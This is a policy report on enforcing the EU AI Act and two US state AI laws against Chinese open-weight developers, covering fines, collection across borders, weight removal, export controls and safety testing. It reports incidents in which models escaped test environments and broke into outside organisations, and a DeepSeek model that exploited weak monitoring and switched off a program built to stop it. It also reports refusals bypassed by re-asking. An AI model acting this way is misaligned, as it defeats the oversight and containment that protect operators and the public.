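The second set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said that the Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. Most of the large Chinese developers appear not to have published the summary. Some of the companies contacted were in Asia, and it would be surprising if DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not among them. But this is an inference, since "Asia" could also mean South Korean or Japanese companies.

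The Commission did not identify the recipients of its requests, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, an AFP report in The Star. No Chinese developer is publicly known to have received or answered one. The requests are a preliminary step, so receiving one doesn't mean the Commission suspects a company of anything serious.

### The separate inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

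The requests that made headlines in the autumn concerned incidents involving two US companies' models. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

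OpenAI and Anthropic both replied. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January. These would be the first against model providers under the Act.

These cases may also be hard to win. The Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. A case against a Chinese developer over a missing summary would avoid that problem, because the developer has already released the model. The dispute would be over whether the developer had placed the model on the EU market, and a company that sells API access to Europeans would probably lose.

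### Who has published a training-data summary?

The best public evidence on compliance comes from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin. Its researchers looked for the summaries that every provider must publish and graded those they found against the Act and the Commission's explanatory notes. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the results as of 7 August, five days after enforcement began.

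They found 39 summaries and judged that another 20 models should have had one. They left out models whose developers have until 2027 to comply. A single summary can cover several models, so these counts don't show that two-thirds of models complied. Google, for example, published one document for a whole model family, while Anthropic published separate ones.

Only one of the summaries came from a Chinese provider, MiniMax. AIAL named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei among the companies that had recently released models without a summary. It thought Moonshot's Kimi K3 should particularly interest the AI Office because of the model's reported capabilities.

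The researchers may have missed a summary on a Chinese company's website, since they complained that summaries were very hard to find and that they came across some only by accident. Their count is also four months old and predates the Commission's requests, so a developer that received a letter on 24 August could have published its summary in September.

Western companies didn't do especially well either. Most of the 38 summaries that AIAL graded got a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness. No provider had listed the websites it crawled for data, which the Commission's template calls for. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for the related GPT-5.6 Sol, although it might not need a second one if both came from the same base model. But the large American developers have mostly published something, however vague, and most of the Chinese ones apparently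 haven't.

### Codes of practice and representatives

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers the duties of model providers, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No large Chinese developer was on the list, and none is known to have joined since.

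The other code covers labels on AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, and helps companies comply with a different part of the Act. More than 180 organisations had signed it by early August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Zhang Ying wrote in a commentary for Internet Law Review, republished by Huxiu, that no Chinese model developer had signed and that the only Chinese company listed was the computer maker Lenovo.

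A developer can decline to sign either code without breaking the law. Meta signed the labelling code but rejected the general-purpose code, and it must obey the Act either way. A provider that doesn't sign the general-purpose code must show in some other way that it complies, and the Commission warns in its guidelines that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and access. A Chinese developer that ignored the code and published nothing would therefore be an obvious candidate for such a request.

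Finding out who has appointed an EU representative is harder because the Act creates no public register of them. The Commission's template for training-data summaries has a space for the representative's name, but if a developer publishes no summary, outsiders usually can't learn it. No Chinese developer is publicly known to have appointed a representative under the AI Act, though MiniMax's summary should name one if the company has.

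DeepSeek may have an easy way to appoint a representative under the AI Act. In 2025 it appointed Prighter, a Vienna firm founded by Mätzler, as its privacy representative. Mätzler writes that Prighter also represents providers of general-purpose AI models, though he doesn't name them. DeepSeek would have to give Prighter a second mandate, because the privacy mandate wouldn't cover the AI Act.

### Why have so few Chinese developers complied?

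The transition period explains the missing summaries for older models such as DeepSeek's V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which was released about three weeks before the cut-off, but not those for V4 and K3.

Releasing a model under an open licence doesn't exempt its developer from the summary or the copyright policy, though some developers may believe it does. Zhang explained this correctly to Chinese readers the day after enforcement began. But the same commentary wrongly equates the threshold for systemic risk with about 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has nearly ten times as many and still falls well below the threshold. A company that relied on the 70-billion figure could prepare for the wrong set of duties.

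A developer could also deliberately refuse to comply by claiming that the AI Act doesn't apply to it. DeepSeek made that claim about EU law to Italy's privacy regulator in January 2025, but no developer is known to have made it about the AI Act. Alibaba in particular would struggle to do so, since Zhang reports that Siemens is building Qwen models into its industrial software through an expanded partnership with Alibaba Cloud.

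Zhang suggests a more political reason for not signing the labelling code. A Chinese company that signs it and promotes its open models heavily in Europe may encourage Beijing to restrict the export of model weights. But these companies already publish their best weights for anyone to download, as Beijing almost certainly knows, so a form describing training data would add little to that risk. MiniMax's summary also suggests that Chinese law doesn't prevent a company from publishing one.

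The most likely explanation seems to be that the companies gave the summaries low priority. The Commission couldn't fine anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026, and AIAL counted the summaries within a week of that date. DeepSeek likewise appointed a privacy representative only after the Greek authority ordered it to. MiniMax may have paid more attention because it is listed in Hong Kong, but Z.ai is listed there too and AIAL found no summary from it.

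The August requests should make the reasons clearer. A company that had overlooked the duty could fill in the form within weeks of receiving a formal letter. If it still hasn't done so a year later, refusal becomes a much more likely explanation. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, so outsiders can only watch for new summaries.

### Thirty-six people

The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In late September, the New York Times reported that the Office's AI safety unit had about 40 people and that a shortage of staff and money had hampered enforcement (cited in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). That is roughly one person for each company that received a request in August. The Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and hire outside evaluators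 who have had no recent contracts with the company they are testing.

A small team could test K3 or V4-Pro fairly quickly, since it wouldn't have to negotiate for access. It would need far more time to turn the results into a decision that survives a challenge in the EU's courts. With OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission took about three months after the disclosures to ask specific questions about them, even though those companies respond to its inquiries. A 36-person unit that is also preparing two high-profile cases has good reason to put off dealing with a Beijing laboratory that doesn't respond.

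Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In November, three civil-society groups, two members of the Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what providers report about their compute and test results. The Office can already check test results for Chinese open-weight models by running them, but it has no comparable way to check the compute figure on which V4-Pro's status as a systemic-risk model depends.

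Virkkunen is not known to have answered these critics directly, and her statements on enforcement have been general. In a LinkedIn post at the end of August, before Voss's remarks and the November letter, she wrote that the Commission was "ready to take all necessary steps" to make companies comply. In a conference speech reported in early October, she said the EU would keep enforcing its rules. As reported, she did not mention more staff for the Office or action against a Chinese developer in either statement.

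## What can be enforced if a foreign developer ignores an order?

The Commission might fine a laboratory in Beijing €15 million for ignoring its letters, or California might win a default judgment against it. If the laboratory doesn't pay, the authority can seize any property the laboratory has in its territory, but it can expect almost no help from courts elsewhere. A company with Western customers or subsidiaries may have plenty to seize, while one that only uploads weights may have nothing. The regulator could then turn to companies within its reach, such as Hugging Face or a cloud provider, but the AI laws give it little power over them.

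### Why courts don't collect other countries' fines

In 1825 Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that "the courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the US Supreme Court explained that a law is penal in this sense if it punishes a wrong to the public rather than giving a remedy to an injured person. Henry Attrill, a director of a New York company, had sworn falsely that investors had paid in all its capital. Collis Huntington lent the company $100,000, and it became insolvent without repaying him. New York law made a director who signed such a statement liable for the company's debts, so Huntington won a judgment there and tried to collect in Maryland. Maryland's highest court refused because it regarded the liability as a penalty. The Supreme Court disagreed because the law gave a lender a way to recover what he was owed.

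SB 53's penalties are penal by that test, because only the attorney general can seek them and the amount depends on how serious the violation was rather than on anyone's loss.

The rule can limit enforcement even between US states. Wisconsin won penalties in its own courts against a Louisiana insurer that had failed to file returns with the state's insurance commissioner, but in *Wisconsin v. Pelican Insurance Co.* (1888) the Supreme Court refused to help collect the money. The Court later required states to honour each other's tax judgments, but in *Nelson v. George* (1970) it said they need not enforce each other's penal judgments. If Moonshot kept money in New York and none in California, California's attorney general might have to ask a New York court to help collect a penalty as a courtesy.

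A European fine would be no easier to collect in America. Hinshaw's *GDPR and the Uniform Foreign Country Money Judgments Recognition Act* points out that the model law many states use for foreign judgments excludes "a fine or other penalty", although courts may still recognise one voluntarily. Kastlová's *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR* (2024), written for the EU's data protection authorities, uses the example of a Dutch fine of €525,000 on Locatefamily.com for having no EU representative. The AI Act also requires one. Kastlová concluded that American courts would very probably refuse to collect such a fine, and she knew of no case in which they had collected a foreign penalty as a courtesy.

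Compensation is easier to collect abroad than penalties. IAPP's *Privacy across borders* notes that the rule against enforcing foreign penalties doesn't apply to individuals who sue for their losses, and Kastlová cites an Arizona court that let a foreign regulator recover the cost of its investigation. But neither the AI Act's chapter on models nor the two state statutes give people a right to sue for harm a model causes.

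### Would a Chinese court collect?

Chinese courts enforce some foreign judgments. Under the *Civil Procedure Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the winner of a foreign case can apply to an intermediate court, relying on a treaty or on reciprocity, which roughly means that the other country's courts would enforce a Chinese judgment. In 2017 a court in Wuhan enforced a Los Angeles judgment of about $147,000 over a share sale, after a federal court in California had enforced a Chinese judgment.

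However, a Chinese court must refuse to enforce a foreign judgment if the foreign court lacked jurisdiction or if the judgment violates China's sovereignty, security or public interests. *Thus Spoke Chinese Judges on Foreign Judgments Recognition and Enforcement* (Yu, 2024) summarises an article by two Supreme People's Court judges on the 2023 amendments. Chinese courts now check the foreign court's jurisdiction under a mixture of foreign and Chinese rules, so a laboratory that only uploaded weights could raise its objection to California's jurisdiction again.

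A state's penalty would probably fail before reaching those tests, because the system is meant for civil and commercial disputes. A Commission fine is also an administrative decision, so there is no foreign court judgment to enforce. China has treaties on civil judgments with France, Italy and some other EU members, but they don't cover Commission fines. The 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments wouldn't help even if China joined it, because it excludes administrative matters.

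### What could an authority seize at home?

An authority does not need a foreign court's agreement to enforce a penalty against property the developer has in the authority's own territory. Under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission can enforce a fine through the ordinary procedures of any member state where the company has assets. California and New York can likewise use their own courts and sheriffs.

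Customer payments are probably the best target if the developer sells API access but owns little in the West. If a San Francisco start-up owes Moonshot $40,000 for last month's use, California can seek that money from the start-up. A California court can also order Moonshot to sign over future payments. But customers who pay in advance by card owe the developer nothing, so the state would have to seize the money while the payment processor still held it. A developer that expected this could have customers pay an affiliate in Singapore.

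Bank balances are easy to move, and an order served on a bank's New York branch doesn't freeze accounts at its branches abroad. New York's highest court held this in *Motorola Credit Corporation v. Standard Chartered Bank* (2014), so the attorney general couldn't reach an account in Hangzhou by serving papers on the Bank of China in New York.

A subsidiary's servers and accounts belong to it and not to its parent. To take them for the parent's debt, a state would have to show that the two companies were really one. California's appeals courts have allowed this against a limited liability company but refused it against a corporation. The state could more easily pursue the parent's shares in the subsidiary, or money the subsidiary owed the parent.

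EU law might make it easier to hold a local subsidiary liable. In *Sumal* (2021), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that a customer could sue a Spanish subsidiary over its German parent's cartel if the two companies formed one economic unit and the subsidiary's business was linked to the cartel. However, the AI Act's fines apply to "providers", and whether a provider's subsidiaries can also be liable is untested.

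A New York stock listing gives a foreign developer reason to pay a fine, though it gives the state nothing to seize directly. Alibaba's American shares belong to investors, so the attorney general can't sell them to pay Alibaba's fine. But Alibaba has to tell investors about significant legal proceedings, and an unpaid judgment would worry its banks. In 2024 it agreed to pay $433.5 million to settle an American shareholder suit, while denying wrongdoing. That is about forty times what California and New York together might seek from a developer that released two frontier models and ignored both statutes. Alibaba would almost certainly pay such a penalty or contest it in court.

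A laboratory in Hangzhou with no foreign subsidiary, no foreign sales and a free Hugging Face account could ignore the same penalty, much as Clearview has ignored its European fines. DeepSeek and Moonshot are in between, because they sell API access abroad. Even the Hangzhou laboratory might have to pay later, because a money judgment lasts ten years in California, where the state can renew it, and twenty in New York. If the laboratory opened an office in San Francisco in 2033, California could collect then, with interest.

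### China's rules on answering foreign regulators

Regulators also want information, most of which is in China. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law requires official approval before anyone gives that information to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body. A company that hands it over without approval risks a fine of up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000). If the consequences are serious, the maximum fine rises to 5 million yuan and the company can lose its business licence.

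The law doesn't define "law-enforcement body", but the AI Office probably is one when it investigates a company that it could later fine. The article has no exception for harmless data, so on a literal reading DeepSeek would need approval to tell the AI Office how many operations it used to train V4. The article would not require approval for DeepSeek to publish the same number on its website, because that isn't giving data to an authority.

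American courts don't accept a foreign law against handing over evidence as an automatic defence. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a French statute of this kind didn't deprive American courts of the power to order a French company to produce evidence.

China has also made rules against foreign laws themselves. Paul Hastings' *China expands legal toolkit to counter foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction* explains that the first set, from January 2021, concerns foreign measures that restrict Chinese parties' normal trade with third countries. A typical example would be American sanctions that stop a Chinese company from buying Iranian oil. The 2021 rules hardly fit AI regulation, such as a Californian law on models available in California.

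The State Council's Decree 835, of 13 April 2026, is much broader. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”*, officials consider whether a foreign measure breaches international law, whether the foreign state has an "appropriate connection" with the conduct, and whether the measure harms China or its companies. If they announce that the measure is improper, nobody may carry it out or help others do so. A Chinese company that must comply anyway can apply for permission. Anyone who violates a specific prohibition order risks fines, trade restrictions and limits on travel and data transfers. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* reports that the commerce ministry then issued China's first blocking order, against US sanctions.

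Beijing has used the decree against the European Commission at least twice. In May 2026 the justice ministry condemned the EU's investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security-screening equipment. On 19 August it also condemned the Commission's inquiry into JD.com's planned takeover of the German retailer Ceconomy, and barred everyone from complying, according to Xinhua's *China says EU's probe into e-commerce giant JD.com unlawful* (2026). The ministry complained that the Commission had demanded broad and unnecessary information located in China. *China voices opposition to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules* (2026) adds that the Commission sent some of the demands to banks in China.

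The AI Office sent its first information requests five days after the JD.com announcement. A request for DeepSeek's training records would look much like the demands Beijing had just condemned. The Office could reply that it asks American companies the same questions and that DeepSeek supplies its model in Europe. But Beijing condemned the demands in the JD.com inquiry even though buying a German retailer also has an obvious connection with Europe.

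China is not known to have made a similar finding about the AI Act or either state law. If it made one about the AI Act, Alibaba would have to choose between a European fine and Chinese penalties, unless Beijing gave it permission to answer. Western companies could also face lawsuits, because the decree lets Chinese companies sue anyone who harms them by carrying out a condemned measure. If Apple removed DeepSeek's app under such a measure, DeepSeek could seek compensation in China, where Apple has a large business.

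### Chinese controls on exporting weights

Beijing could also stop a Chinese laboratory from releasing weights, which no foreign regulator can do. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, is certain that Beijing has this power and infers that officials found the risks of releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could eventually change their minds. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to limit foreign access to the most advanced models.

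On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed formal controls. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Public comment closed on 15 November, and no final version is known to have appeared by early December. In the meantime, exporters must register before selling a listed technology abroad or licensing it for use there. The proposal excludes technology already public through open-source release or academic papers, so it wouldn't affect existing copies of V4 or K3.

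Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) reports the commerce ministry's explanation of how the controls would treat new models. China would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and require a licence to export technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but selling access through an API, app or website would not. Open-source releases would get near-automatic approval.

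So far the system has let releases continue. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing, according to an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV (cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The account also said companies can continue commercialising their models "as usual" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Moonshot and Tencent both published new weights in November.

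The proposal may already have influenced what developers release. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, which has reduced hacking skills, a week after the announcement. The ministry told journalists that it had consulted major companies beforehand, so Moonshot could have known about the proposal in advance. Moonshot may also have had other reasons for reducing the model's hacking skills.

Tighter Chinese licensing could help foreign regulators collect fines. If Beijing restricted weights but not APIs, Chinese developers would do more of their foreign business through paid access. Those sales give a Californian court jurisdiction and give the Commission something to seize.

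### Can regulators order others to remove a model?

If the developer can't be moved, a regulator might turn to the companies that distribute or use its model. Its powers over them are patchy:

| Company | European Union | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Model repository or code host | No power in the AI Act's chapter on models; notices under the Digital Services Act; orders from some national courts | No power in SB 53 or the RAISE Act; federal law protects hosts |
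| Cloud company running a copy | Usually no duties as the model's provider | Not covered merely for running someone else's model |
| App store | Notices; removal orders over an AI system that poses a serious risk | No power in either statute |
| Business using the model | Rules on AI systems and personal data | Existing rules for its industry |

The AI Act lets the Commission order a provider to withdraw a model, but such an order probably wouldn't bind Hugging Face, which isn't the provider of the models it hosts. A withdrawal achieves little if Hugging Face keeps offering the files, but a court is unlikely to impose duties on repositories that the legislators didn't.

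The AI Office has more power over a developer's own chatbot. Under Article 75, when one company makes both a model and the system based on it, the Office has the powers of a market-surveillance authority over that system. If nothing else will eliminate a serious risk, EU law lets such an authority require the removal of online content, and then the blocking of a website or app. In an extreme case, the Office could therefore act against DeepSeek's app through an app store. It couldn't easily use this power against the weights, because under the Act a model is only one component of a system.

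The Digital Services Act only partly fills the gap. Its definition of illegal content is broad enough that weights supplied in breach of the AI Act might qualify, but Hugging Face could reject a notice about them, as Apple and Google did with Berlin's. The Digital Services Act also sets out what an official removal order must contain, but the power to issue one must come from another law, and none clearly provides it for general-purpose models. Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's chapter on these models, and its powers under that chapter cover only providers. National authorities may have powers over hosts, but they can't enforce that chapter.

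A national court might intervene. French law lets a judge order anyone who can help prevent or stop harm from online content to do so, and Hugging Face has an office in Paris. But judges can be cautious with this power. In December 2025, a Paris court refused the government's request to suspend the Chinese retailer Shein's website over illegal goods, finding the measure disproportionate. A missing training-data summary would be a much weaker reason to remove a model.

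California's attorney general might first win an injunction against the developer under an older law, then ask Hugging Face to obey it. *Hassell v. Bird* (2018) suggests this would fail. A lawyer had won a default judgment against a former client over reviews on Yelp, and the trial court ordered Yelp, which wasn't a party, to remove them. The California Supreme Court reversed that order. Three of the four justices in the majority relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that generally stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of other people's content. Weights that DeepSeek uploads to Hugging Face look like other people's content too, although this is untested.

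Section 230 would give a cloud company weaker protection if it ran the model itself. A court might treat the model's answers as partly the company's content because the company's servers produce them, even though DeepSeek supplied the weights. A legislature could therefore regulate access to foreign models more easily through cloud companies than through repositories.

Businesses that use the model are the easiest to reach. National authorities in the EU can make a company withdraw an AI system that breaks the rules, no matter who trained the model inside it. Once the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a company selling a high-risk system will also have to document how it used any pre-trained model, which is difficult if the model's developer published little. In New York, the office that administers the RAISE Act is part of the department that supervises banks and insurers. The department's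 cybersecurity rules already require these companies to assess the risks of their systems. An examiner wouldn't need any power over a Chinese developer to ask a bank why it relies on that developer's undocumented model.

### What removal does after people have copied the weights

Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM-2 in April 2024 shows how little removing published weights can achieve. Its researchers released the weights under an open licence, then took them down within about a day because they had missed a toxicity test that the company required before release. Other people had already copied the model and soon reposted it on Hugging Face, and commercial services also offered it. Microsoft acted voluntarily and controlled the original page, so a regulator dealing with a reluctant developer could hardly expect to do better.

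The image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 was far more widely used when the AI company Runway removed its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024. Programs that loaded the model from Runway's page stopped working, but another account offered a copy, and programmers only had to change the address in their code.

A cooperative repository would struggle to find every copy. It can detect identical files by comparing their digital fingerprints, but compressing or fine-tuning a model changes the fingerprints. The repository would have no copyright reason to remove most copies, because the MIT and Apache licences allow copying, and Apache's copyright licence is expressly irrevocable.

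Copies outside Hugging Face are even harder to remove. Chinese developers often publish on Alibaba's repository, ModelScope, and a European or American regulator would need Alibaba's cooperation to remove models from it. Regulators can't see private copies. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes would fit on an ordinary 2-terabyte drive, and a company with a gigabit connection could download the model in just over three hours.

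Removal can still inconvenience people who haven't downloaded a model, and it matters more for the largest models. If the main Western clouds stopped offering K3, many users who can't afford to run it themselves would lose access, even though the weights remained online. The clouds would have to agree to stop, or a government would need a law that compelled them.

### Official bans and trade powers

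Governments have mostly relied on their simpler power to control what they buy and what their staff may use. Christakis and Raj list restrictions on DeepSeek at the US Department of Defense, NASA, the Department of Energy and Congress, and on government devices in countries including Australia, Taiwan, Canada, Belgium and the Czech Republic. New York banned DeepSeek from state government devices in February 2025, more than a year before it finished amending the RAISE Act. The US government extended its restrictions to civilian federal agencies in October 2026.

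Procurement rules can also affect private companies. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 bars the Pentagon, with some exceptions, from using AI developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer, and extends the ban to contractors' work for the Pentagon. These contractors therefore have a strong reason to avoid DeepSeek's models, even if no one fines DeepSeek. It is less clear how such a ban applies to a model that an American company made by heavily retraining DeepSeek weights.

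The federal government's trade powers could reach much further than either state's AI law, but the best-known one, the Commerce Department's Entity List, is of little use here. The department added Z.ai to the list in January 2025, which restricts exports of American technology to the company but doesn't stop Americans from downloading its GLM models.

Commerce's rules on foreign information technology, which date from a 2019 executive order, are more relevant. They let the department prohibit Americans from acquiring or using technology from companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, including China's, if the technology poses an undue or unacceptable security risk. In June 2024 Commerce used them to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States and, from that September, from updating it there. Banning only the developer of an open-weight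 model would achieve less, because downloaded weights keep working without updates, while antivirus software becomes much less useful. Commerce doesn't appear to have used the rules against an open-weight model.

If it did, developers and users would have a good argument that the emergency-powers statute behind the rules exempts weights. The statute doesn't let the president restrict trade in "informational materials", and federal judges relied on that exception in 2020 when they blocked parts of President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Weights are information in an obvious sense, although the government could reply that people run them as software.

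In 2024 Congress passed a law on TikTok, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025. The law penalises app stores and hosting companies that distribute an app controlled by a foreign adversary, so the government can enforce it without collecting penalties in China. It covers services on which users share content with one another, so it doesn't apply to an uploaded model file. Congress would have to pass a new law to penalise Hugging Face or an American cloud company for distributing a Chinese model.

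## Would binding these developers make AI safer?

If Moonshot or DeepSeek complied with all three laws, its models would probably become somewhat safer, because it would have to look for dangerous abilities before release, when it could still address them. Most of the duties would achieve little once the weights were public. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

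### What each duty can still do

The risk assessment before release is the most useful duty. For an open-weight model, it should cover both the version the developer releases and the versions an attacker could make from it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China jointly report that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's latest model for a few thousand dollars in computing. A developer that finds a dangerous ability therefore can't rely on training the model to refuse, and has to remove the ability or keep the weights private.

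Moonshot tried to remove hacking ability from K3.1 Pro. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), it took hacking-related data out of the training text and the reinforcement-learning exercises, and kept general coding skills. Somebody could train the hacking skills back in, but that probably takes more data and expertise than removing refusals does. A bigger limitation is that Moonshot had already published the weights of K3, without these cuts, three months earlier.

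Neither state law would have required the cuts. Under both, a large developer must assess catastrophic risks and publish a summary, but it may then release the model unless its own framework forbids it. The AI Act is stricter because it also requires providers of systemic-risk models to reduce the risks they find.

The framework duty could make a voluntary promise binding. Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If Moonshot became a large frontier developer and put this promise in its SB 53 framework, California could seek a penalty for breaking it. But Moonshot could leave the promise out, or drop it later. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that a company that changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Many of the protections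 that American laboratories describe in their frameworks, such as filtering requests and suspending accounts, would cover only Moonshot's own app and API.

SB 53's rule on weight security covers only unreleased weights, so it stops applying to a model's weights once the developer publishes them. It still matters before release, and for any stronger version the developer keeps private. For example, a developer that withholds a model because it is good at hacking needs to stop thieves from publishing it.

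Incident reporting loses most of its value when a model's weights are public. SB 53 counts unauthorised access to a model's weights as an incident if it leads to death or injury, but anyone who downloads weights under the MIT License is authorised. The law also covers catastrophic harm that a downloaded copy helps to cause, but the developer may never learn of it. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that whoever breached several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek may have useful records if the attacker used its API, but it has none if the attacker ran a downloaded copy. A developer can still report incidents it sees in its own laboratory, such as a model deceiving its operators.

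Monitoring use after release also works only on the developer's own service, which a careful criminal would avoid. The developer can watch for dangerous modified versions and publish a corrected model, but it can't make anyone switch to it.

### How far behind are the open models?

The case for binding these developers is weaker if closed models could already do, long before, every dangerous thing that their models can do. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on a common index and finds the first publicly available closed model that matched it. On 3 December, the best open model, K3.1 Pro, had the score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

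The gap in hacking ability seems to be larger. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Barry and AISI used different tests, so these figures don't show that the gap grew over the summer.

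All of these numbers are fairly uncertain. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, even unintentionally, so the public results may understate the gap. Raschka adds that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. However, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports another index on which K3.1 Pro beat Fable 5.1 at launch and trailed only Claude Opus 5.5.

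AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to fix their software, using the best closed models, before similar abilities become available without safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Five months later, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer found that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview.

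### How well do the safeguards work?

The most detailed government test of a Kimi model is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had earlier found DeepSeek's R1-0528 far easier to jailbreak than American models. UK AISI and CAISI published the K3 results on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the deadline it had set for releasing the weights.

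In one test, K3 had to build attacks using 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In another test, K3 had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this result doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-protected company.

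K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The testers got around these refusals by asking again.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found more mixed results. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and sent it 30 openly malicious hacking requests, with and without jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. But when CAISI asked it to build attacks without saying that the purpose was criminal, it refused none of the ten tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models tested.

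The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a worse result from the non-profit SaferAI, which found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given. The wording of the tasks may explain much of the difference. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested the model with its refusals intact.

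A Chinese safety group has also found problems with DeepSeek's latest model, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The group found in October that the model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions, but that in long tasks it could still obey deceptive instructions, exploit weak monitoring and switch off a program designed to stop it.

### What do Chinese developers publish about safety?

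Chinese developers publish very little about the safety of most of their models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted 857 models released by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had published safety results that readers could match to the model, and only nine had them by launch. The count probably includes many small or old models that nobody would expect to be dangerous, so it is weaker evidence about flagships. But CAISI found that Z.ai had published no results on safeguards, hacking ability or resistance to hijacking for GLM-5.2, which was its flagship. Moonshot is unusual in having described how it reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking skills.

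Independent ratings are also poor. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, reports the summer grades from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. DeepSeek got an F, and the highest grade was only a C+, for Anthropic. The other two Fs went to Mistral, a French company, and xAI, an American one that mostly keeps its best models closed. So being Chinese or publishing weights doesn't fully explain a low grade. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, suggested that the top companies may do better because they are richer and have worked on safety for longer.

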